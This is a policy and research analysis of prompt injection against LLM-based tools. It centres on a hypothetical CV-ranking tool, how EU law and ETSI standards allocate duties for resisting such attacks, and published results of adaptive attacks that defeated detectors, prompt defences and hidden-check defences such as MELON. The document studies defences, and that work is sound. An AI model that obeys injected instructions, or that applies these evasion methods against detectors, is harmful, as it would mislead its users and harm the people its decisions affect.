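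Sotiropoulos refers firms to public catalogues of threats. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes two of them, a "Top 10" for applications built on language models and a broader collection called the AI Exchange. The US non-profit MITRE publishes a third, ATLAS. These catalogues are the closest thing to an attack list, though none is compulsory. They mostly describe techniques and classes of attack, so a firm still has to choose the actual inputs for its tests.

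Sotiropoulos suggests that a chatbot's builder test against the OWASP Top 10, especially for instructions hidden in uploaded PDFs, and automate checks against common attack patterns. Automated checks can catch an old weakness that returns after an update, but if they only replay past attacks, they are poor evidence of how well the chatbot would withstand an attacker who adapts, as CAISI's tests on agent hijacking showed. He also recommends penetration tests, red-teaming and outside testers, which should come closer to a real attack. His advice on provision 2.2 and on testing doesn't set a minimum number of attack attempts or a maximum attack success rate.

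Suppose one builder replays 50 old attacks against its hiring tool and blocks them all. Another hires a red team, which succeeds in 8 of 400 attempts, and then removes the tool's access to email. Both can show an auditor a threat model, a set of controls and test records. The first builder's record looks better, but 50 blocked attacks are consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 6%, even if real attackers use nothing new. The second builder's red team was actively trying to break the tool and succeeded 2% of the time, and removing email access reduced what a successful attack can do.

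ETSI has assigned the question of evidence to a separate document on "conformance assessment", TS 104 216, which the European standard describes as guidance on evaluating and validating systems against the provisions. In January 2026, after ETSI had published the standard, techUK reported that TS 104 216 was still in development. The first firms to adopt the standard therefore had no attack list, success rate or test method from that document. ETSI also lists TS 104 216 among the references that may be useful but "are not required for conformance". Even if it contains a strict test, a firm could follow the standard without using that test, unless a customer or certifier insisted.

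A further companion document doesn't fill the gap, because it adds no requirements. When ETSI (2026) announced the standard, it promised a technical report on generative AI with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026) has sections on direct and indirect prompt injection and on red-teaming. But the verbs it defines include "should" and not "shall", so it can only recommend measures.

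### How a system can withstand an unsolved attack

The code requires systems to withstand attacks, but Provision 3.4 warns that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after firms have applied their controls.

For prompt injection, that warning is justified. As David C explained in his post for the NCSC, a language model has no dependable way to separate instructions from data. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at Pillar Security, argued much the same at a conference in June 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports Fogel's view that no mechanism reliably enforces different privileges for the builder's instructions, the user's questions and the material an agent retrieves. He wants firms to put more effort into limiting what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

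In provision 2.2, "withstand" seems to include limiting the damage from attacks as well as stopping them. If it meant stopping every attack, hardly any firm could comply while letting a language model read text from strangers. The provision also requires systems to withstand "AI system failure", and once a system has failed, only the consequences can be controlled. Sotiropoulos reads it similarly, explaining that defence in depth requires "assuming and handling some level of compromise". The duties to limit permissions and prepare recovery plans also make more sense if some attacks will get through.

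On this reading, both parties can reduce the harm. For example, the hiring tool might read 10,000 CVs a year, of which 100 contain hidden instructions, and 20 of those attacks might work. If the tool can send email, each successful attack might expose other candidates' details. If the builder removes that permission, the 20 attacks still succeed, but they can no longer leak anything by email and may only raise a score. If the model developer halves the success rate, only 10 attacks succeed, and other products built on the same model probably benefit too. A recruiter who reads the CVs before deciding can catch some of the rest.

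Containment also has limits. Fogel described cases in which a list of approved commands made an attack easier, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the limits of the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

He also discussed the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's name for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's "rule of two" would allow an agent only two of these in any session without human approval. Fogel considers both ideas useful for reducing damage, but Poireault quotes him as saying that research has already shown attacks that work with only two of the three. For example, a candidate who wants a better score from the hiring tool doesn't need it to send anything to anyone.

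Limiting the damage also helps much less against jailbreaks. When a user wants instructions for something dangerous, the harm may come from the answer itself, and restricting the model's access to email won't prevent it. The model developer then has to make jailbreaks succeed less often. Sotiropoulos places misuse outside the scope of his guide but still advises model developers to test for jailbreaks.

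Another problem with letting firms decide how much damage is tolerable is that other people may suffer it. Provision 3.1.3 allows a System Operator to choose controls partly by their cost and its own "corporate risk tolerance". Sotiropoulos gives the sensible example that indirect prompt injection is a high risk for a recruitment chatbot but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. But a recruitment agency might tolerate a few manipulated rankings more readily than the honest candidates who lose interviews because of them. An agency that wants a firmer commitment from its supplier would have to write it into the contract, specifying the classes of attack to test, the number of attempts, the highest acceptable success rate and the actions the tool must never be able to take.

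## EU law on a hiring tool built on another firm's model

A customer that relies on a voluntary code has to negotiate its own protection, but EU law makes some of that protection compulsory. Suppose a small firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using a large developer's model that it pays to access over the internet. An employer uses the tool to decide whom to interview. One applicant hides instructions in his CV, the tool ranks him near the top, and a better-qualified applicant does not get an interview. Three EU laws matter here: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, and the new Product Liability Directive on compensation for harm.

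### The legal roles

The AI Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model", and the large developer is its provider. The small firm is the provider of an AI system because it sells the tool under its own name. The employer is the deployer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. In that scheme, the small firm is an integrator, and would also be a fine-tuner if it trained the model further on its own examples.

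The hiring tool is a high-risk system because Annex III of the Act lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. The Act exempts some listed systems from this category because they do only a minor preparatory task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by suitability is profiling. The tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

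An employer can become a provider without writing any software. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk tool or changes a general-purpose chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one, such as ranking CVs. The chatbot's original provider must then help the employer comply, unless it has clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. An employer that regularly pastes CVs into a chatbot may therefore have the same duties as the small firm in this example, without that firm's engineers to help meet them.

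### What the developer must tell the builder

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under Article 53 since 2 August 2025, although those whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to keep a technical file, including the results of their evaluations, and give it to the authorities on request. Developers must also provide enough information so that builders can understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations.

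The second file can contain much less. ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, interaction with other software, architecture, input formats, licence and training data. Attack tests are not on the list. A regulator can therefore obtain the developer's evaluation results, but nothing in the annex specifically entitles the builder to them.

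The builder still has a reasonable argument, because a model's tendency to follow instructions found inside documents is plainly a limitation, and the builder can hardly secure its tool without knowing how strong that tendency is. But, as under the UK code, a developer might offer only a general warning, and it is unclear whether that would be enough.

### Duties that cover only the most capable models

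Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which is specific to the most capable models and could affect the EU market, public safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that other general-purpose models are exempt from robustness and cybersecurity obligations. If the builder chooses a smaller model, the model's developer must provide documentation but has few other duties relevant to attacks.

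The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the infrastructure that runs it. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the purpose of the testing is limited to "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and one job applicant who unfairly gets ahead of others is not an obvious example of such a risk.

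Developers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance with these articles. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. This commits them to withstanding attacks, including known ones, but only in their mitigations for systemic risks. Every signatory must address four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer could satisfy this part of the Code by making its model very hard to jailbreak for weapons advice, even if the model still followed an instruction written in a CV.

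A wider reading has some support. If thousands of recruitment products use the same model, one published technique may work on many of them, and the definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights that spreads "at scale across the value chain". Injection can also let an attacker use an agent with access to a company's network to attack that network, which is closer to the cyberattacks in the Code. Nolte and colleagues infer that Article 55's cybersecurity duty extends to the attacks on AI that Article 15 lists for high-risk systems. However, the recital on that duty links it to systemic risks, and most of its examples concern theft, leaks and the circumvention of safety measures. The developer in this example could plausibly defend leaving hiring tools out of its risk assessment, but would find it harder to justify omitting injection altogether.

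The Commission has been able to fine developers over these duties since 2 August 2026.

### How resilient the tool must be

The builder's main duty is in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than computer scientists do. Nolte and colleagues explain that in the Act it means resistance to accidental errors and faults, while resistance to deliberate attacks falls under cybersecurity.

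The European Commission's *Article 15* requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The attacks that technical measures must address, where appropriate, include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A CV with hidden instructions fits that description well. The applicant had permission to submit a CV but not to instruct the tool, so if the builder objected that he was authorised, the objection looks weak. It would be stronger for a jailbreak by a recruiter, who is an authorised user, although Nolte and colleagues still think jailbreaks should be treated as a cybersecurity matter.

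"Withstanding Known Attacks" also proposes a test under which a weakness is specific to AI if it would disappear when the builder replaced the model with fixed rules written by people. A keyword counter would not follow a hidden instruction, so by this test the weakness is specific to AI. But the counter would give a higher score to an applicant who filled his CV with invisible keywords, so a builder that stopped using language models would still have to deal with hidden text.

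Nolte and colleagues argue that "appropriate" means the provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, given the system's purpose and the state of the art, but need not achieve complete resistance. They note that the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attacks, and they suggest that the lower standard reflects the provider's lack of control over attackers. That explanation is only partly convincing for injections, because the builder controls what the tool may do after reading an applicant's text, even though it can't control what the applicant writes.

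Under Article 15, the relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article is stricter than the UK code in one respect, because the builder must consider harm to honest applicants even if its customers would tolerate it.

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component, followed by one of the whole system. Suppose that the model follows hidden instructions in 10% of malicious CVs, and that the builder's filter catches 80% of malicious CVs. If the two defences failed independently, the attacker would succeed in:

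10% × 20% = 2% of attempts

But the wording that gets past the filter may also be the wording the model is least likely to recognise as an attack. In the worst case, every CV whose attack works on the model also gets past the filter, and the success rate stays at 10%. The builder has to test the filter and the model together to measure the combined success rate.

The builder must also write instructions for the employer. Article 15 requires these to state the tool's accuracy, and Article 13 requires them to describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the builder tested. Neither article fixes a format, so one builder could report an attack success rate across 1,000 attempts and another could describe its results in a paragraph.

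### The delay and the grace period

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems are presumed to comply if they follow a harmonised standard, which is one the Commission has formally accepted for this purpose. The Commission had asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. EN 304 223 came from a different body, ETSI, and following it does not by itself create the presumption.

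If the builder lawfully sells the first copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new private employers after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This gives the builder an incentive to keep a weaker foundation model, because doing so triggers no new obligations. Replacing it with one that resists injection better might well count as a significant design change, and the builder would then have to comply in full. It is less certain whether adding a filter would count. In practice developers retire old models, so a builder that rents one over the internet may not be able to keep using it for long.

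### Making the developer help

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendments added "AI model" to the list of supplies, which removes any doubt that the large developer is covered. They also made breaches of this paragraph subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Small firms face the lower of the two amounts, so a builder with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €60,000. The agreement, like the other high-risk duties, becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027.

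Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes what such an agreement might contain. For Article 15, he suggests that suppliers could share the model's possible vulnerabilities, its safeguards, the scope and methods of testing, and updates when they become available. Suppliers should share some of this without being asked, because the builder can't ask about a model change it doesn't know about. They should provide other information on request, for example when the builder is investigating a suspicious ranking. The builder may also need records from the developer, because a firm that uses a model over the internet usually can't see the developer's logs.

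Schnurr warns that attackers could exploit information about vulnerabilities. He suggests sending the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party, though he concedes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this. The concern is stronger for working attack inputs than for success rates, because telling the builder that 3% of injections succeeded in a stated test would help an attacker very little.

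The supply chain can also be longer than in this example, since many builders access a model through a cloud company and have no contract with its developer. Article 25(4) seems to require an agreement between the builder and every supplier, which Schnurr considers impractical. He proposes that each firm deal only with its direct supplier, which would then obtain what it needed from the next firm up.

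Schnurr's most contentious proposal would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, though a supplier that knew of such a use and accepted it would still have to help. The exclusion would protect developers from duties they never expected, but if the main developers all adopted it, a small recruitment firm would struggle to find a model it could lawfully use. The proposal has limited support in Article 25, which contains an exclusion of this kind for the original providers of whole systems but none for suppliers under paragraph 4. Schnurr wrote before the amendments became law, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, although he alone is responsible for his conclusions.

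### When fine-tuning makes the builder a model provider

A builder who writes a system prompt or connects a database does not become a model provider, because neither step changes the model. Fine-tuning does change the model, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, firms that modify a model take on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

Under an indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the builder becomes a provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original model has systemic risk and the builder can't find out or estimate how much computing power its training used, the builder can instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

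A small firm will not come near this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens takes about:

6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 operations

That is about 1/100,000 of the threshold. A firm that crossed it would have a model provider's duties only for its own modification. The threshold measures only computing power, so a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections without crossing it. The builder, as the provider of the system, remains responsible for that result under Article 15.

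### Is susceptibility to injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell digital products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", based on an assessment of the product's risks. This sounds like a general duty to withstand known attacks. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirement applies from 11 December 2027.

However, the Act may not cover the tool. It applies to hardware and software products, and to remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to work. If the employer uses the hiring tool only in a web browser, the tool may be a pure online service outside the Act. If the builder also supplies a desktop program or phone app, that software and the builder's own servers behind it are covered. It is less clear whether the developer's hosted model is covered, since the builder did not design it. A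 downloaded model inside the program would be a component, and the builder would have to exercise due diligence in choosing it.

If the Act does apply, the literal answer to the question is close to yes. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and it counts as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively in practical conditions. Prompt injection is publicly known, and anyone who can edit a CV can attempt it. On this reading, no firm could sell a covered product in which a language model reads text from strangers.

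The legislators can hardly have intended that result, and usual practice in computer security supports a narrower reading. Nolte and colleagues quote the definition from the US catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, in which a vulnerability is "an instance of one or more weaknesses". A general tendency to confuse data with instructions is a weakness, and an instance would be version 2.3 of the hiring tool forwarding other candidates' files when a CV contains an instruction to do so. The builder can fix that by removing the tool's access to email, even though the model's tendency remains.

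The narrower reading is more workable, but it shouldn't excuse a builder who doesn't know about a weakness because it never tested. The requirement depends on a risk assessment, and an assessment that left out injection would be inadequate for a tool that reads strangers' CVs. A fair test would be whether the builder knows of a practical route from an injected instruction to real harm and has left it open. Some cases would still be hard. If a red team raises a candidate's score in 2% of attempts, the builder knows a route exists but may have no way to close it.

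The same uncertainty affects a reporting duty that applies earlier, from 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. If general susceptibility to attack counted as a vulnerability, manufacturers could have to report every CV that successfully attacked the tool.

A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Union copied this rule into the AI Act in July 2026. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must still cover the Article 15 requirements, so the builder can't use this route to avoid examining attacks on the model.

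### Who pays for the harm

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use online. People can claim compensation without proving negligence, but they must show a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

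In this example, the claim would probably fail on the damage requirement. Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. Lost income, a breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough on its own. The applicant who lost her interview has suffered none of the listed kinds of damage, and the employer can't claim because it is a company.

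The result could change if she could prove that the rejection caused a recognised psychological illness, which would be difficult. She could then sue the builder as manufacturer of the tool. She could also sue the developer as manufacturer of a component, if the model was itself defective and made the tool defective. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the tool's design, for instance because the builder let a single unreviewed score decide who was rejected. It is uncertain whether a model is defective merely because it sometimes follows injected instructions, since competing models do too. A model that performed much worse than its competitors, or than its developer had advertised, would be easier to call defective.

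Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. They presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. The cheating applicant's part in the harm does not reduce what the builder owes the victim.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the product was still under its control and the defect came from a missing security update. Both the hiring tool and the hosted model remain under their makers' control, so neither firm could ignore an attack technique published after launch without risking liability.

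The "state-of-the-art" defence gives manufacturers little help. It protects them only if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time. Anyone can discover a vulnerability to prompt injection, so being unable to prevent it fully does not satisfy the defence. Member states may also exclude the defence for certain products.

### Who owes what

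| Party | Duties already in force | Duties from December 2027 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Information for builders; for systemic-risk models, adversarial testing and cybersecurity | Written agreement to help the builder | Whether it must disclose injection results, and whether Article 55 covers this attack |
| Tool builder | Reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities, if the Cyber Resilience Act covers the tool | Article 15; no known exploitable vulnerabilities, if covered | What success rate is "appropriate" |
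| Employer | Data protection law | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell the builder about risks | How closely a recruiter must check the rankings |

The legal position therefore depends heavily on the date of the attack. If the applicant sends his CV in March 2027, the AI Act does not yet require the tool to resist the attack. The developer must have supplied its documentation, and data protection law would apply if the tool leaked other candidates' details, but the contract between builder and employer mostly governs a false ranking. If he sends it in March 2028, the builder must be able to show that the tool's resistance was appropriate. If the builder launched the tool before 2 December 2027 and has not significantly changed it since, however, the March 2027 position still largely applies.

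## Twelve published defences tested against adaptive attackers

A builder that must show its tool's resistance to attack is "appropriate" will need test results, which depend heavily on the kind of test. A static test replays a fixed list of past attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the next attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

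Nasr and 13 colleagues published the paper in 2026 at USENIX Security, an academic computer security conference. The group includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product.

The problem is older than language models. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recall in *AutoDojo* that many defences for image classifiers withstood fixed attacks but broke when somebody adapted the attack to them. In a 2020 study, researchers broke 13 defences whose designers had already tried adaptive tests.

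### How the attackers adapted

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposed some inputs, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, kept the best and used them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients.** A program used the model's internal values to calculate which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
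- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model received a reward for each partial success, and training made its rewarded behaviour more likely. It could also read the method section of the paper that described the defence.
- **Search.** One language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 tries at each scenario.
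- **People.** More than 500 participants entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know which defence was running, or whether there was one.

The team checked every successful attack by hand because an automated attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving its goal.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the 12 defences on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), two of whom helped to build AgentDojo, describe how it works in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. An agent gets working tools in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat. Each of the more than 900 tests pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries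 to an outside server. The injection sits where a stranger's text would normally appear, for example in the body of an email.

After the agent finishes, a program checks whether the calendar entries were sent out, which avoids the errors of a judge model. The benchmark also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, so a defence that blocks everything scores poorly.

AgentDojo's own attacks are static, and the static test in this study used a single hand-written template. Nasr and colleagues chose 80 pairs from the office, travel and chat settings for the adaptive attacks. Their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini were as follows.

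| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
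| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a designer who tested only on that model could have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing.

### Added instructions and training

The simplest defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks where trusted and untrusted text begin and end, and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model keeps following it. Against these defences, the static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded in more than 95% of scenarios.

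The 1% figure comes from Spotlighting on a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, Spotlighting barely affected even the static attack. Both defences rely on the model to follow an instruction about which instructions to obey. They also emphasise the user's task, which doesn't help much when the injected action looks necessary for that task.

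A third defence of this type, RPO, targets jailbreaks. Its designers used a program to find protective wording that worked against a set of earlier attacks. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the adaptive attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time.

Training changes the model itself. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) start with ordinary examples in which a model receives an instruction and some data. They insert an unrelated instruction into the data, then train the model to prefer the answer to the original instruction over the answer to the inserted one. When the inserted instruction always came at the end, the model learned to ignore whatever came last, including real requests from users, so they put about half of the insertions at the beginning.

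On AgentDojo's static attacks, this training reduced the success rate for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters from 14.7% to 1.9%. Nasr and colleagues then attacked the trained model, which they call MetaSecAlign, with their adaptive search and succeeded in 96% of scenarios. The median successful attack took 37 tries, compared with 14 on the original Llama model. The extra tries make an attacker's work harder, but only slightly if a program writes the attacks.

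Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against two other defences of this type, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. StruQ also trains a model to separate instructions from data, while Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Most of the successful attacks imitated the style of system-level instructions. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge the source of a text largely by how it sounds.

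Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the classifier throughout its training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used.

### Detectors and hidden checks

An injection detector is a classifier that examines incoming text and blocks or removes whatever looks like an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google hasn't published how its detector, Model Armor, works. Detectors appeal to builders largely because they don't require changes to the foundation model.

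On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of the detectors and in 71% against PIGuard. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score and could tell when a new wording was closer to evading detection. Many of the successful injections looked like routine business messages. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block real business messages, and the table suggests that some detectors already do. PIGuard lowered the adaptive success rate by 29 percentage points, but it also reduced ordinary task completion by 35 points.

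Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. That seems fair, as long as builders don't rely on a detector to stop more determined attackers.

The remaining defences depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a separate model the suspicious text and asks it to repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably distracted it, so the software rejects the text. Nasr and colleagues got past this defence in every case by using reinforcement learning to find text that passed the check and still switched the main model to a different task.

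*MELON* (2025) describes a defence that runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once, in a hidden run, with a neutral task such as summarising the same documents. The software records the tool calls from the hidden run and raises an alarm if a similar call appears in the normal run. For example, summarising does not require sending an email, so an attempt to send one in both runs suggests that the call came from the documents and not from the user.

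MELON stopped the static attack completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Llama model, however, the adaptive search succeeded against it in 76% of scenarios, even though the attacker didn't know about the hidden run. The search happened to find injections that worked in the normal run but not in the hidden one. When the attacker knew the design, it could look for such injections deliberately, and its success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, and the design of a published defence can't stay secret for long.

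### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favours the human attackers, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. So a skilled individual was roughly as good as the program. The perfect result came from many people trying varied ideas, and a popular product also faces many attackers.

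The 100% figure is consistent with most attempts failing. In one challenge against Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode switched on, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from about 11% to 0.4%, though somebody eventually got through. Spotlighting didn't consistently reduce the success rate. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful submissions was higher with Spotlighting (44%) than without it (29%), perhaps because different people took part in the two challenges.

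### What a replayed attack can show

The automated search tried disguises, encodings, other languages and unusual formats. The inputs it produced were new, but when Nasr and colleagues looked through them, they noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

Whether a system satisfies a rule about known attacks can depend on whether the rule covers exact published inputs or published techniques. The MetaSecAlign model with Spotlighting withstood exact published inputs 99% of the time, but failed in 99% of scenarios when attacked with a published technique. A builder could truthfully report either figure, but only the second is much help in judging how the system would fare against attackers who reword published inputs.

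A static test is still an easy first check, since a system that fails one is plainly unsafe. But passing one can't show that a defence detects a technique, because the defence may only detect particular wording. This problem is worse when designers train a defence on the same public attacks they later use to test it.

### How far the result carries

The attackers in this study had advantages that many real attackers lack. For example, a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV gets no confidence score from the hiring tool, may never learn whether the instructions worked, and is unlikely to be able to send the same employer 800 versions.

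Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can beat it by running a cluster of ordinary graphics processors for a day. This standard is sound for a designer who claims near-complete protection, but less helpful to a builder who wants to know how many attacks to expect next month, because cost and inconvenience deter people.

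Attackers often did not need the large budgets. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the defence and the model. An attacker who can buy the hiring tool, or open a trial account, can also test CVs on it privately and send the employer only the one that works.

Another objection is that a static test gives the attacker one try per scenario, so part of the difference may come from repetition and not from adaptation. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, kept the scenarios and models the same and found that attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first try and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 adaptive rounds. That looks like strong evidence for adaptation. But if each try succeeded independently 1% of the time, 15 tries would give:

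1 - 0.99^15 = 14%

Repetition could therefore explain much of that increase, but it is a poor explanation for the detectors' results. A classifier normally gives the same text the same label, so repeating an attack that PIGuard blocks would not help the attacker. The rise from 0% to 71% must have come mostly from rewording.

Nasr and colleagues also tested most defences one at a time, whereas a careful firm would combine several. They say that their attacks still succeeded when they stacked detectors, but they give no separate figures for this. They do report discouraging results for the MetaSecAlign model with an outer defence added. With PIGuard, the search succeeded in 64% of scenarios, about the same as the 61% for PIGuard on the original Llama model. None of these combinations limited what the agent could do. The team left out designs such as CaMeL, which limits the harm prompt injection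 can do, because most of the chosen attacks were bound to fail against them. The results are therefore not evidence against permission limits.

The headline figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences either, because Nasr and colleagues followed each designer's own test where they could. A "success" might mean a harmful answer in one case and an unauthorised email in another, and they warn against such comparisons. The AgentDojo results in the table are easier to compare, but the team had to leave out some goals for Protect AI, and results varied a lot between repeated runs of the search.

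The most important qualification is that against GPT-5 Mini with a defence in place, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, well below the headline rate. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have closed the gap, but they didn't test this. They also conclude that added instructions give the model no extra protection. This is true for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting was associated with a fall in the success rate from 75% to 47%. Chance differences between the 80 scenarios would not normally produce a fall that large, although variation between runs leaves some doubt.

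### What tests in 2026 added

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with a much weaker attacker, which had six rounds to improve an injection and saw only whether it had worked. PIGuard again reduced the static attack's success rate to 0% on AgentDojo. The adaptive attack succeeded 28% of the time when PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but only 0.8% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

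That low figure is mostly due to the model, so the model's developer influences the result more than the builder's add-on does. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding PIGuard stopped about half of those successful attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70% to 47%. A builder who can choose the model would usually do better to pick a more resistant one and leave out the detector.

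Ma and colleagues also tested whether extra information helps the attacker. When they let it see PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, apparently because it concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote injections that the agent ignored. This was one experiment with one model, but it weakens the objection that Nasr and colleagues succeeded only because their attackers could see the scores.

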